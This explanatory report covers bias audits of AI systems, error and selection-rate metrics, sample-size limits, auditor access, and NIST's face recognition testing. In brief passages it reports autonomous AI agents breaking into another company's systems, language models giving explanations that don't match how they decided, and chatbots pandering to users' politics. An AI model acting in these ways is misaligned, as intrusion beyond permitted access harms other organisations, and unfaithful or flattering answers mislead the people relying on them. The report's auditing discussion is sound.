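# Independent Bias Audits of AI Systems Before Deployment, and How NIST Tests Face Recognition

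## What a bias audit is and what it measures

A bias audit is a structured check of whether an AI system makes more errors, or gives worse outcomes, for some groups of people than for others, usually groups defined by race, sex or age. Most of the systems audited identify or sort people. They might compare travellers' faces with passport photos, rank job applicants or pick out benefit claims for investigation. *Addressing the Regulatory Gap* (Hartmann, Laranjeira de Pereira et al., 2024) cites a case from Rotterdam, where a system for detecting welfare fraud frequently labelled immigrants as fraudsters.

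To count errors, an auditor needs to know the right answer in each case. This is fairly easy for face recognition, because two photos either show the same person or they don't. It is much harder for hiring, because nobody learns how the rejected applicants would have done the job. Audits of hiring tools therefore mostly compare the share of each group that got through, rather than error rates. Face recognition researchers use the term "demographic differential" for a difference in error rates between groups defined by race, sex, age or place of birth.

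### Who carries out the audit

In AI, some writers use "audit" to mean a check of compliance with a standard, as in accounting, while others mean a targeted experiment on one aspect of a system. The second sense comes from the original "audit studies", which Hartmann and colleagues trace to government economists looking for racial discrimination in housing. Neither sense specifies who should do the audit.

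Raji, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Outsider Oversight*, set out the conventional labels. In a first-party audit, a developer examines its own product. In a second-party audit, the other party to a contract examines it, such as a city that checks face recognition software before buying it. In a third-party audit, an ostensibly independent body does so. Hartmann and colleagues keep these labels but use "second-party" for contractors paid by the developer, such as the big consulting firms. Birhane, Steed and colleagues (2024), in *AI auditing*, count anyone with a contract with the audited company as an internal auditor, including the "independent auditors" that large platforms must hire under the EU's Digital Services Act. A consultancy that tests a hiring tool at the developer's expense can therefore be called a third-party, second-party or internal auditor, depending on the definition.

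All of these people can use the word "audit" because its shared meaning requires little. For Raji and colleagues, an audit compares a system's performance with what someone expects of it, in order to hold somebody accountable. Birhane and colleagues also require independence, but only from the team that built the system, so a separate team inside the same company qualifies. Other writers require more. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024) classes work by contractors as self-assessment unless robust safeguards against conflicts of interest are in place. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), which concerns the safety and security of the most advanced models, reserves the term for third parties with deep access to non-public information. That would exclude most tests by journalists and academics, although such outsiders uncovered some of the most striking cases of bias. Because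 definitions vary so much, a company's claim to have had its product audited is difficult to verify, as Costanza-Chock, Harvey and colleagues complain in *Who Audits the Auditors?* (2023).

A third-party audit can be defined as one done by a body separate from both the system's developer and its buyer. Contractors are hard to classify because they are separate firms but may depend on the developer for their fee and for permission to publish. Who paid and who controlled publication therefore matter more than what the auditor is called. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) gives an example from outside bias auditing. After autonomous OpenAI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company, the only external investigation was by three researchers who spent six days at OpenAI's offices working on seven pre-agreed questions. OpenAI could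 redact any non-public information from their report.

An auditor's access also depends on whether the company consents. In a cooperative audit, the company agrees to take part and gives the auditor access it could have refused. In an outsider audit, the auditor works without the company's consent, using whatever is available to the public or a paying customer.

### Testing before deployment

Deployment is the point at which a system starts to affect decisions about real people. Before that point the software exists, but much of what will determine its errors may not. The airport has yet to install its cameras. The employer has not advertised the job, so there are no applicants, and the police force has not decided which officers will review the software's suggestions. An evaluator therefore has to find substitutes, such as stored photographs, recruited volunteers or made-up applications,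 and the results hold for the software together with those substitutes. Whether they carry over to the real setting is a further question, and the answer can differ from one buyer to the next. ("Before deployment" is also relative to the buyer: software that is new to one city may have been running in another for years.)

Face recognition testers classify tests by how much of the real setting they include. A technology test runs the software on stored images. A scenario test puts volunteers through a simulated setting, such as a mock boarding gate. An operational test examines the system in its real setting and with its actual users, so it requires at least a pilot deployment.

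Audits are seldom both independent and done before deployment. Stanford HAI's *Radical Proposal* (2021) reports the view of Deborah Raji, a researcher on algorithmic accountability, that companies typically do their internal audits before deployment and rarely publish them. In Hartmann and colleagues' scheme, audits by researchers and civil society come after deployment. I think this is because outsiders can't test a product that nobody has released. An independent audit before deployment needs a developer that hands over its software, a buyer that insists on a test, or a law that requires one. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal measurement agency, relies on the first of these for face recognition, testing algorithms that developers send it.

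### Scores, thresholds and two kinds of error

Face recognition software does not directly answer whether two photos show the same person. It computes a similarity score, and someone has to choose a threshold, the score at or above which the system declares a match. In one-to-one comparison, the kind that unlocks a phone, the system compares two photos to confirm an identity. It can go wrong by matching two different people or by failing to match two photos of the same person. Each error has its own rate:

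- False match rate (FMR) = comparisons of different people that the system declares a match ÷ all comparisons of different people
- False non-match rate (FNMR) = comparisons of the same person that the system declares not to match ÷ all comparisons of the same person

Two photos of the same person usually score high and photos of two different people usually score low, but the ranges overlap. A blurred photo lowers the score of a genuine pair, and photos of two siblings can score high even though they show different people. Raising the threshold rejects more false pairs but also more genuine ones, and lowering it accepts more of both. Better software or better photos can reduce both errors, but moving the threshold reduces one while increasing the other, so a false match rate means little without the false non-match rate at the same threshold.

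In one-to-many search, the system compares one photo with every face in a database. The false positive identification rate (FPIR) covers people who are not in the database at all:

- FPIR = searches for people not in the database that still return someone at or above the threshold ÷ all searches for people not in the database

Every face in the database adds another chance of a false match. If the comparisons were independent, a search of N faces would have an FPIR of 1 − (1 − FMR)^N. Real comparisons aren't quite independent, and some search software works differently, but the formula shows roughly why a threshold that is safe for unlocking a phone can produce too many false matches to be useful in searching a large database.

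Two further measures need no knowledge of the right answer, and suit hiring:

- Selection rate = people selected from a group ÷ all people in that group who applied
- Impact ratio = a group's selection rate ÷ the selection rate of the most selected group

The four-fifths rule treats an impact ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination. It is a rule of thumb from US guidelines on employee selection, in which the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, or EEOC (1978), described how federal agencies would generally interpret such ratios. Under the same guidelines, a smaller difference between groups can still count against an employer if it is statistically and practically significant, and a larger one may not count if it is based on small numbers or if special recruiting has made one group's applicants atypical. The EEOC's *Title VII and AI* (2023) discusses how the law behind the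 guidelines may apply to AI hiring tools.

The rule has since lost its official standing. In June 2026 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026) concluded that the guidelines "embrace an unconstitutional reading" of the Civil Rights Act. By 9 December the EEOC had approved a final rule rescinding them, according to SHRM's *EEOC Rescinds Longstanding Employee Selection Guidelines* (2026). Private plaintiffs and state agencies can still use the Act to challenge selection methods with unequal effects, according to the National Law Review's *The EEOC’s Regulatory Agenda* (2026), published that July. Employers therefore still have a reason to calculate the ratio.

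### One threshold, two groups

Suppose a gym lets people in by comparing their face at the gate with the photo on file for the card they present. Some visitors borrow a friend's card, and people under 30 do so more often. The gym uses a match threshold of 0.80 for everyone and records 1,000 attempts from each age group. All the numbers are invented.

| Attempts at the gate | Aged 30 and over | Under 30 |
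|---|---|---|
| Own card, let in | 882 | 784 |
| Own card, refused | 18 | 16 |
| Borrowed card, let in | 1 | 20 |
| Borrowed card, refused | 99 | 180 |
| Total | 1,000 | 1,000 |

Here "selected" means let in. For the FPIR, suppose the gym stopped using cards and searched each face against a list of just 20 members, and that the comparisons were independent.

| Measure | Aged 30 and over | Under 30 |
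|---|---|---|
| FNMR | 18 ÷ 900 = 2% | 16 ÷ 800 = 2% |
| FMR | 1 ÷ 100 = 1% | 20 ÷ 200 = 10% |
| FPIR, 20 faces | 1 − 0.99^20 = 18% | 1 − 0.90^20 = 88% |
| Selection rate | 883 ÷ 1,000 = 88.3% | 804 ÷ 1,000 = 80.4% |
| Impact ratio | 1.00 | 80.4 ÷ 88.3 = 0.91 |

Members of both groups face the same 2% risk of being wrongly turned away, so a manager concerned about that error will find nothing wrong. The gate also comfortably passes the four-fifths rule. But a stranger who finds a young member's card is ten times as likely to get in with it as with a card from the other group. Which gap matters depends on how the software is used. If police used it to search a database of suspects, a false match could put an innocent person under investigation, and equal false non-match rates would not protect against that.

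The gym could raise the threshold only for visitors under 30. Suppose that at 0.88 the gate admits 2 of the 200 younger visitors using borrowed cards and refuses 120 of the 800 using their own. Their FMR falls to 1%, but their FNMR is now 15%, against 2% for the older group. Equalising the false match rates also lowers the younger group's selection rate to 68.2% and the impact ratio to 0.77, so the gate now fails the four-fifths rule.

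Better software might make both error rates the same for everyone, at 1% and 2%. Even then, one in 883 of the older visitors let in would be using a borrowed card, against one in 393 of the younger ones, because younger visitors borrow cards more often. A group's base rate is the share of its members for whom the correct answer is "yes" (here 90% and 80%). When base rates differ, no system that makes errors can give both groups equal false positive rates, equal false negative rates and positive decisions that are equally likely to be correct. Alexandra Chouldechova proved this in 2017, and *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) explains her result. Equal selection rates also conflict with the other criteria, according to work reviewed in *The Pokémon Theorem* (2026).

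The proof is short enough to follow from Bayes' rule, as *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022) shows. Write p for the base rate and PPV for the share of positive decisions that are correct. Then, in the gym's terms,

FMR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNMR).

If two groups have the same PPV and the same FNMR but a different p, their false match rates have to differ.

This conflict lay behind the best-known dispute about algorithmic fairness. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica criticised COMPAS, a tool that predicts whether defendants will reoffend, because its errors fell unequally on Black and white defendants. The company behind COMPAS replied that calibration, which requires a given score to imply the same risk in every group, was the more appropriate criterion and showed that the tool met it, as *Beyond traditional assumptions in fair machine learning* (2021)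 recounts. Both sides' figures could be correct, so an auditor has to choose a measure by asking whom each error harms. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* argues that the choice depends on the decision, with equal false positive rates for detention and perhaps equal false negative rates for a screening test that only triggers a second look.

### The kinds of test

Different tests measure different aspects of a system's bias. The smallest gap between groups that a test can detect depends on the sample size and the auditor's access to the system.

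| Kind of test | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| Technology test, such as NIST's on stored face images | How do error rates differ between groups when all the software gets the same images? |
| Scenario test with volunteers | What changes once real cameras and live people are involved? |
| Outsider audit | Does a product within public reach work worse for some groups, whether or not its maker wants to know? |
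| Paired test, with inputs identical except for a sign of group membership | Does that sign alone change the result? |
| Cooperative audit | What can an auditor find with access that the company could have refused? |
| Legally required audit | How does the system score on the measures that the law prescribes? |
| Study of records from a system in use | What happened to the people it was used on? |

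## What an auditor can detect with a given sample and level of access

A small test can easily miss rare errors, so a face recognition system that makes none in the test may still make some in use. Auditors therefore report an error rate with a confidence interval, roughly the range of true rates that fit the test results. If the test were repeated 100 times, about 95 of the resulting 95% intervals would contain the true rate.

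### The rule of three

Suppose a system's true error rate is p, and an auditor runs n independent trials, meaning that an error in one does not change the chance of an error in another. The chance of seeing no errors at all is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of p that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

If an auditor finds no errors in n trials, the 95% upper bound on the true error rate is about 3/n, an approximation called the rule of three. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. Zero errors in 400 searches is therefore compatible with a true rate as high as 0.75%, or one error in 133 searches. To bound a rate at 1 in 100,000, an auditor needs about 300,000 error-free comparisons. Dai, Taha and colleagues (2026), in *Contamination at the Operating Point*, put the false match rate of deployed face recognition systems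 at one in a million or lower. Bounding a rate at one in a million would take about 3 million error-free comparisons.

The approximation works well from about 30 trials, according to NIST statistician Iyer (2015). With only 10 trials, the rule gives a bound of 30%, while the exact bound is 26%. The bound rises to 4.6/n at 99% confidence and 6.9/n at 99.9%.

All this gives only a ceiling on the error rate. To estimate the rate, testers often use the rule of 30, which holds that after 30 errors they can be 90% confident that the true rate is within 30% of the observed one. Observing 30 errors takes about 3,000 comparisons of the same person if the false non-match rate is 1%, and about 30,000 comparisons of different people if the false match rate is 0.1%. According to Iyer's figures, an auditor who wants to be within 10% of the true rate, with the same confidence, needs 276 errors instead of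 30.

### Reusing the same faces

Face recognition testers can make many comparisons from a few people. A thousand people with one photo each make 499,500 pairs. But those pairs are not independent, because someone whose face resembles many others will produce false matches repeatedly. *Biometric Testing Best Practices*, by Mansfield and Wayman (2002), calls both rules over-optimistic for this reason. For example, ten pairs of samples from each of a hundred people do not give as much certainty as one pair from each of a thousand. Reusing people is still better than comparing each only once, since the extra pairs add some information.

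Dai and colleagues measured how much the extra pairs add, using IJB-C, a public set of face images of 3,531 people. Its standard test has 15.6 million comparisons of different people. At a false match rate of one in a million, these gave only as much information as about 2.7 million independent comparisons. The researchers saw 15 false matches at that threshold, equivalent to fewer than three independent ones, which is too few to estimate a rate. Academic papers nonetheless publish IJB-C results at one in a million.

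The number of people in the sample therefore matters most. Even if every pair of people were independent, an auditor would need 7,747 people to expect 30 false matches at a rate of one in a million, or 2,450 people at a rate of one in 100,000. To measure the false match rate among, say, Black women over 60, the auditor needs that many people from that group.

An auditor who ignores the reuse of faces across comparisons can also find differences that don't exist. Fogliato, Patil and Perona (2023), in *Confidence Intervals for Error Rates in 1:1 Matching Tasks*, simulated two equally accurate algorithms on 50 people with five images each, and calculated confidence intervals by six methods. Three of the methods could have led an auditor to conclude that one algorithm was worse. One of the three was the simplest method, which treats all comparisons as independent, and its intervals became less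 reliable as the number of people grew. Fogliato and colleagues recommend the Wilson interval, a standard method that works for rates near zero, in a version adjusted for repeated faces. They consider the problem particularly relevant to bias assessments, where some groups have few images.

### Splitting the sample by race, sex and age

A bias audit has to divide its sample, and the uncertainty grows quickly. Suppose 2,400 volunteers each make one attempt at a gate and the system makes no errors. If the volunteers are spread evenly over two sexes, five racial groups and four age bands, the rule of three gives these bounds:

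| Group | People | 95% upper bound on the error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 2,400 | 0.125% |
| One sex | 1,200 | 0.25% |
| One sex in one racial group | 240 | 1.25% |
| One sex in one racial group and one age band | 60 | 5% |

Real samples are rarely so even. If one racial group made up 3% of the volunteers, it would have 72 people, or nine in each combination of sex and age. Zero errors among nine people is compatible with an error rate of 28%. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains that drug safety researchers also apply the rule to subgroups. When nobody in an age or sex group has had a side effect, they use it to estimate the highest rate at which the side effect could still occur in that group.

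Small groups cause a similar problem for selection rates. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues, 2025) calculates how large a group must be for any result to be statistically significant. A difference is significant at the usual 5% level if a gap at least that large would arise by chance less than 5% of the time when the groups are treated alike. If a system rejects 30% of people overall, it would have to reject at least six members of a group of ten for the difference to be significant. If it rejects 90% overall, the group needs at least 35 members, all of them rejected, which would happen about 2.5% of the time without any bias. This limits audits of hiring tools, because an employer that turns down nearly everyone could reject every applicant from a small minority without producing significant evidence of bias.

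A fixed threshold such as the four-fifths rule has the opposite flaw, since it applies in the same way to ten people as to 10,000. If a tool passes half of all applicants whatever their race, three or fewer people in a group of ten will pass about 17% of the time, and the tool will then fail the rule by chance. Ferrara and colleagues propose replacing the threshold with a test that adjusts to the size of the group. It uses a standard large-sample formula if at least 30 people were selected and at least 30 rejected, both inside and outside the group. Otherwise it uses a Bayesian calculation suited to small counts. This should prevent many false accusations, but it can't find bias that the sample is too small to reveal.

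### Many comparisons and false alarms

The table's final row describes one of 40 cells. If there is no bias and the auditor compares each cell with everyone else at the 5% significance level, about two cells will look biased by chance. If the comparisons were independent, the probability of at least one false alarm would be 1 − 0.95^40, or 87%. An audit that reports its most striking subgroup without saying how many others it checked is therefore weak evidence of bias.

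The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% threshold by the number of comparisons. With 40 comparisons, the threshold for each is 0.125%, and the chance of any false alarm stays at or below 5% even if the comparisons are related. The correction requires a larger sample. Suppose a system wrongly turns away 1% of one group and 2% of another. To have an 80% chance of detecting that gap, an auditor making a single comparison needs about 2,300 people in each group, with one attempt per person. With the correction for 40 comparisons, the auditor needs about 4,900 in each group.

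The same correction applies to upper bounds. If an auditor wants to be 95% confident in all 40 bounds at once, the 3 in the rule of three rises to about 6.7, so finding no errors among 60 people limits the error rate to about 11% instead of 5%. An auditor can often use a smaller sample by naming a few important comparisons before the test and treating any surprise elsewhere as a lead to check on new data.

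### "No significant difference"

Testing by the National Physical Laboratory found higher false positive rates for Asian and Black people in British police searches at a lower accuracy setting. The Home Office then announced that it had bought a new algorithm, which had "no statistically significant bias", according to the statement quoted in Eastern Eye's *Home Office admits tech bias as facial recognition checks fail minorities*. This means that chance could plausibly explain any gap the test found, not that the measured or true error rates were equal. Such a result is easier to get with a small sample.

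Suppose a system wrongly turns away 4 of 200 white volunteers and 8 of 200 Black volunteers. The observed rate is twice as high for the Black volunteers, but the difference of two percentage points has a 95% confidence interval from about −1.3 to +5.3. The difference is not statistically significant, but the data are still compatible with a gap of more than five points. With very large samples, even a gap that few people would care about can be statistically significant. For instance, a gap between 1.00% and 1.02% would be significant with four million independent comparisons in each group.

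To show that there is no important gap, an auditor should decide beforehand how large a gap would be important, then check that the whole confidence interval lies below that size. Even if both groups had observed error rates of exactly 1%, ruling out a gap of half a percentage point in either direction would take about 3,000 people per group. A statement like the Home Office's would be far more informative if it included the interval.

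### Three levels of access to data

So far I have assumed that the auditor can collect a suitable sample, but often the company or agency running the system decides what data to hand over. Zaccour, Binns and Rocher (2025), in *Access Denied*, simulated audits to see how much this matters. They trained one model to predict whether people released on parole in Georgia would reoffend within three years, and another to predict which low-income New Yorkers had public health insurance. The datasets had 25,835 and 221,702 records.

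The researchers kept 30% of each dataset for auditing and measured the gap between racial groups on it. Then they made the audit data worse in various ways and checked whether the result still fell within the confidence interval from the full audit data. They repeated this over 100 random splits. Because the models' racial gaps were fairly small, they also created versions with large gaps by reassigning 95% of the people with a positive prediction to the disadvantaged group. The researchers acted as both company and auditor, so they knew what each audit should have found.

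| What the auditor receives | A similar real case | Result in the simulations |
|---|---|---|
| Only counts of right and wrong decisions for each group | Dutch human rights institute's 2021 investigation of childcare benefit fraud detection | Accurate, even with some random noise added to protect privacy |
| Individual records, with the model's predictions or a way to obtain them | ProPublica's analysis of COMPAS | Accurate if the sample was large and complete |
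| Individual records without predictions, plus the type of model and its settings | La Quadrature du Net's 2023 analysis of a French benefits algorithm | Similar accuracy for a given test sample, but the auditor needed extra data to rebuild the model |

Small samples could reverse the finding. When the parole model's true rate of labelling people as likely reoffenders was seven percentage points higher for Black people than for white people, over 10% of samples of 1,000 people and 25% of samples of 500 showed a higher rate for white people. In the third scenario, the auditor has to use most of the records to rebuild the model. For the parole data, Zaccour and colleagues estimate that this auditor would need about 160% more records for at least 90% of the results to fall within the original interval.

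Missing information was just as damaging. When the auditor had to run the health insurance model on records with fields removed, the results became unreliable after only two or three of its least important fields were gone. The parole model could lose five to seven. Missing fields tended to hide large gaps between groups, and an auditor who doesn't know which fields the model uses may not notice that any are gone. Blank entries for only the disadvantaged group also distorted the results. When 1% of that group's values were missing from the five most important fields, on average only 72% of results from the second kind of access stayed within the original interval, and 25% from the third.

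Synthetic data, meaning artificial records generated to resemble real ones, did worst. Some consultancies and campaign groups promote it as a way for auditors to work without seeing personal data. All four generators the researchers tried understated racial gaps, and one, PrivBayes, produced data in which the groups appeared to be treated equally whatever the true gap was. An auditor given such data could easily clear a biased system in good faith.

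Noisy counts were much more reliable. The random noise was added through differential privacy, a technique that prevents anyone from telling whether a particular person's record is included. The counts still led to the right conclusion unless the noise was extremely heavy or the sample had fewer than about 5,000 people, though samples of 1,000 also worked if the noise was moderate.

The least detailed access gave some of the most reliable results, I think because the counts covered the whole audit set. But an auditor who receives only counts has to trust that the company added them up correctly, and can't split them by age if they come only by race. Zaccour and colleagues suggest publishing such counts routinely and giving auditors individual records for deeper investigations. They also point out that their task was one of the simplest in auditing, since they compared two groups at a time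 and gave every auditor the true outcomes and correct racial labels.

### Missing and inferred demographic labels

Auditors often lack data on race because many companies don't collect it and many people decline to provide it. If the data are missing at random, the auditor has a smaller sample and wider confidence intervals. But if people withhold their race for reasons connected with how the system treats them, the estimate itself may be wrong, and a larger sample won't fix it.

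Suppose 200 applicants for a job say they are Black, and a hiring tool selects 80 of them, or 40%. Another 100 applicants don't give their race, and the tool selects 50 of them. The true selection rate for Black applicants could be as low as 32%, if the only Black applicants in the second group are the 50 the tool rejected, or as high as 52%, if they are the 50 it selected. An auditor can't narrow this range from the data without making an assumption about who left the question blank.

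*What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?* (2025) examines audits that compare several ways of reducing bias and recommend one. It tests the effect of removing labels for race, sex or both, at random and otherwise. Missing labels can change the recommendation, but so can ordinary variation between runs of the same audit. An audit should therefore report how much its conclusions vary when all the labels are present, as a baseline for judging the effect of missing labels.

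Auditors sometimes fill the gap by inferring race, for example from surnames and addresses. If the mistakes in these guesses are unrelated to how the system treats people, they make the gap look smaller. Write a for the share of people labelled as group A who really belong to B, and b for the share labelled as B who really belong to A. Then

measured gap = true gap × (1 − a − b).

If two groups have true error rates of 10% and 2%, and a fifth of the people labeled as members of each group actually belong to the other, an auditor would measure rates of 8.4% and 3.6%. The measured gap would be 4.8 points instead of 8.

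When mistakes in labeling people's race are related to how the system treats them, the measured gap can be larger than the true one. For example, a lender's software might turn down 30% of applicants in a poor district and 10% in a rich one, regardless of race. If the districts are equally large, and the poor one is 60% Black and the rich one 40% Black, with white residents making up the rest, the true rejection rates are 22% for Black applicants and 18% for white ones. An auditor who labels everyone in the poor district Black and everyone in the rich one white will report rates of 30% and 10%, a gap of 20 percentage points when the true gap is 4.

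*How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits* (2026) finds that inferred race can hide a real disparity or create a false one in audits that use regression, a method for estimating racial gaps while holding other factors constant. This happens because the estimate for each group becomes a weighted mixture of the effects for several groups. An auditor can partly check for this by collecting self-reported race from a random subsample and measuring how errors in inferred race relate to outcomes. Without that check, I would put little weight on a finding of a small gap or no gap based on inferred race.

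### Outputs, causes and the inside of the model

Even with perfect data, an auditor who sees only a system's inputs and outputs can learn only certain things about it. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, made the best-known case for giving auditors more. With black-box access an auditor can submit inputs and observe the outputs. White-box access adds the model's internal numbers and calculations and the ability to retrain it, while grey-box access covers a limited part of this. The paper also introduces "outside-the-box" access, which means information about how the developer built and tested the system, including its code, documentation and training data. (Some auditors count code and training data as white-box access.)

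While lobbying the EU over its AI Act in 2021, Google argued that there would always be better ways to check a system's performance than direct access to its source code, such as testing inputs and outputs. Casper and colleagues call this claim unsubstantiated, but I think Google was largely right when it comes to measuring a gap between groups. An auditor could find the false match rate for Black women by running enough comparisons, but not by reading the code. The simulations by Zaccour and colleagues support this, since auditors with good data measured the gaps accurately even though none of the auditors saw inside the original model.

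Outputs are much less useful for finding the cause of a gap. If software produces more false matches for one group, the developer may have trained it on too few faces from that group, or the test photos of that group may be worse. An auditor with black-box access can brighten the photos and see whether the scores change. A change would show that brightness matters, but not why or how to fix the problem. The auditor also can't distinguish the model's effects from those of any filters the developer has placed around it. Asking a language model to explain its decision doesn't solve the problem either, because such explanations often don't match how it reached the decision.

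The second limitation is that an auditor learns little about kinds of input that were not tested. The rule of three applies only to cases like those in the sample, so finding no false matches in 300,000 passport photos is weak evidence about blurred images from a street camera. Language models have far too many possible inputs to test them all, and the results depend heavily on which questions the auditor thinks to ask. A company may also behave differently when it knows that an audit is under way.

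Casper and colleagues argue that internal access can help an auditor draw conclusions about inputs they haven't tested. Their example is an audit of whether a chatbot panders to users' politics. Black-box tests can only provide more examples. Showing that the model's internal calculations contain no trace of whether a user is conservative or liberal would be stronger evidence that its answers don't depend on the user's politics. An auditor might look for traces of race in a hiring model in the same way, but finding them would prove less than finding none, because a model can contain information without using it.

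It remains uncertain how much white-box access improves bias audits in practice. The 2024 paper reviews existing research and does not compare audits run with different levels of access. Much of its evidence comes from deliberate attacks on image and language models, a different task from comparing groups, and it describes methods for interpreting a model's internals as imperfect. *Access Denied* tested different kinds of data, so it can't show whether seeing inside a model helps to explain a gap between groups.

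The case for access to training data is stronger. Dai and colleagues tested a face recognition model on a public dataset and found that about 89% of the people in it also appeared in the model's training data. At a false match rate of one in a million, the model failed to match 1.38% of genuine pairs. When the researchers removed the overlapping people and duplicate identities, the figure rose to 19.14%. Removing the same number of people at random made no such difference. An auditor who relied on that dataset without knowing what the model had trained on would have underestimated its rate of missed matches on new faces by a factor of about 14. If the overlap were larger for some groups than for others, the measured gap between them would also be wrong.

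Developers object that deeper access could leak their models or trade secrets. Casper and colleagues suggest letting auditors work at the developer's offices, as nuclear inspectors do at the plants they check, or through software that runs their analyses without letting them copy the model. Legal safeguards such as confidentiality agreements could also help, though these agreements can restrict what an auditor may publish.

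## How NIST tests face recognition software

NIST's test is a cooperative third-party audit that requires only black-box access, so developers have less reason to fear leaks than they would with white-box access. A developer sends its face recognition software in compiled form, which a computer can run but people can't easily read. NIST runs it on its own machines, using photographs that the developer never sees, and publishes the error rates under the developer's name. Entry is free, and the US government pays for the testing.

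The programme is the Face Recognition Technology Evaluation, or FRTE. It has separate tracks for one-to-one comparison and one-to-many search.

### From submission to published result

NIST's *Application and Agreement to Participate in the Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT)* (2021) sets out the entry rules for one-to-many search. It uses the programme's former name, but the procedures stayed the same when the name changed, according to NIST's web page *Face Technology Evaluations* (2016, updated April 2025).

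Companies, universities and research institutes can all enter NIST's tests, but not anonymously. Someone with authority to commit the organisation signs the agreement on paper and mails it to NIST with a business card. The developer runs a validation package on its software, then encrypts the software and sends it in. The developer can withdraw without any public record until NIST receives the software. After that, NIST publishes all the results, so a developer can't see its score and then suppress it.

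Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka (2023), in *Still Face and Iris 1:1 Verification Application Programming Interface (API)*, set out how the one-to-one test works:

1. The software converts each photo into a template, a numerical description of the face in the developer's own secret format. It has about 1.5 seconds per photo.
2. NIST stores the templates and gives them back to the software in pairs. The software has a tenth of a millisecond to return a similarity score for each pair.
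3. NIST knows which pairs show the same person, so it can apply a threshold to the scores and count both kinds of error.
4. NIST publishes the results under the developer's name and a three-digit number that starts at 000. The eighth entry from a company named Acme would appear as acme_007.

Some details of the procedure affect the error rates. Software that can't find a face in a photo must still produce a template for comparison, so the failure can count as a missed match. If software could skip difficult photos, the error rates might not reflect its problems with, say, underexposed dark-skinned faces. When a photo contains several people, NIST uses the highest score from any pair of faces, so a bystander can cause a false match.

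### How NIST chooses the threshold

Scores from different developers' software are not on the same scale. *Face Recognition* (Grother, 2026), slides from a June 2026 talk, gives four algorithms' scores for two photos of John Lennon from different years. The false match rate in the table is the share of pairs of different people that would score at least as high as the Lennon pair.

| Algorithm | Year | Score | False match rate at that score | Outcome |
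|---|---|---|---|---|
| Idemia 011 | 2024 | 6803.72 | Below 1 in 2 million | Strong match |
| Paravision 020 | 2025 | 0.4118 | Below 1 in 2 million | Strong match |
| Cogent Thales A20A | 2014 | 2521 | 48% | Failed match |
| NEC E20A | 2014 | 0.562 | 0.2% | Failed match |

NEC's old algorithm gave a higher score than Paravision's new one, but that score was much weaker evidence that the photos showed the same man. NIST therefore sets a separate threshold for each algorithm. It runs the software on many pairs of different people and finds the score at which the false match rate equals a chosen value. All the algorithms then have the same overall false match rate, so NIST can compare their other errors fairly.

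To compare false matches between groups, NIST sets the overall rate at 0.00003, or three in 100,000, according to its *FRTE Demographics*. By the rule of 30, measuring a rate that low takes about a million independent comparisons. NIST applies each algorithm's threshold equally to everyone and calculates the rate separately for each combination of sex, age group and region of birth. It compares high-quality portraits of people who share all three characteristics. This test is harder than comparing random strangers, and more realistic if impostors choose documents belonging to people who resemble them.

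To measure missed matches, NIST compares good portraits with the poorer photos that officials take of travellers arriving at airports. It uses a stricter threshold for this test, set to give an overall false match rate of one in 100,000. NIST uses the poorer photos because missed matches depend heavily on image quality, while false matches occur even with excellent photos when two people look alike.

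In one-to-many search, NIST tests two ways of using the software. In "identification", the software returns only faces that score above a threshold, and a system might act on them without human review. In "investigation", there is effectively no threshold, and the software returns a ranked list of candidates for a person to examine. Every search for someone who isn't in the database then returns only wrong people, so the false positive identification rate would always be 100%. The useful measure is how often the list omits the right person when that person is in the database. The test doesn't measure whether a detective would reject the wrong candidates, because no detective takes part.

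### History and current status

US government testing of face recognition began with the FERET programme in the 1990s. In 2002, NIST and several defence bodies ran a Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT), which tested ten companies' systems on 121,589 images of 37,437 people. According to NIST's history of the programme, the 2006 test used sequestered data, meaning images that developers had not seen. By 2010, NIST was testing entries from seven companies and three universities on images of nearly four million people.

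These tests were occasional, so a developer with new software might have to wait years for the next one. In 2017 NIST began accepting entries at any time, but each developer had to wait at least 120 days between entries, according to Biometric Update's *NIST to launch ongoing Face Recognition Vendor Test*. The minimum wait is now four calendar months.

In 2023 NIST split FRVT in two. FRTE tests whether software can recognise whose face is in a photo. The Face Analysis Technology Evaluation (FATE) tests other tasks, such as estimating a person's age, judging whether an image is good enough to use and detecting whether someone has blended two faces to make a fraudulent passport picture. A good FATE result for estimating age is therefore no evidence that a company's software can recognise people.

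NIST paused the programme for about a month, until 8 September 2025, to upgrade its computers and add new datasets (Biometric Update, *NIST face, iris biometric tests on hold for system upgrade*). Testing stopped again that October when the federal government shut down for lack of funding (Biometric Update, *Biometrics identity services caught in crossfire of Washington funding stalemate*).

NIST's testing is running again in late 2026. According to Biometric Update's *biometric testing* page, NIST released a one-to-one report on 1 September, and differences between demographic groups persisted. *NIST sets new accuracy threshold for entry into 1:N face recognition evaluation* (Singal, 2026) reports that in October the agency set a minimum one-to-one accuracy for newcomers to the one-to-many track. NIST (2019) had already asked developers to show high one-to-one accuracy first. The rule keeps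 the weakest software out of the one-to-many results, so those results probably make the market look better than it is.

### Which photographs NIST uses

*Face Recognition Vendor Test Part 3* (Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka, 2019) is the programme's best-known bias study. It used four collections of US government photographs: police mugshots, portraits from immigration benefit applications, visa photos and pictures of travellers at the border. According to NIST, the collections together held more than 18 million images of more than 8 million people. The bodies NIST thanks for image data include the Department of Homeland Security, which runs US border controls.

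Other tests have used profile views and webcam photos. The one-to-one track had six scenarios in October 2026, including images from kiosks, according to the software company Neurotechnology. Some border and kiosk images show more than one face.

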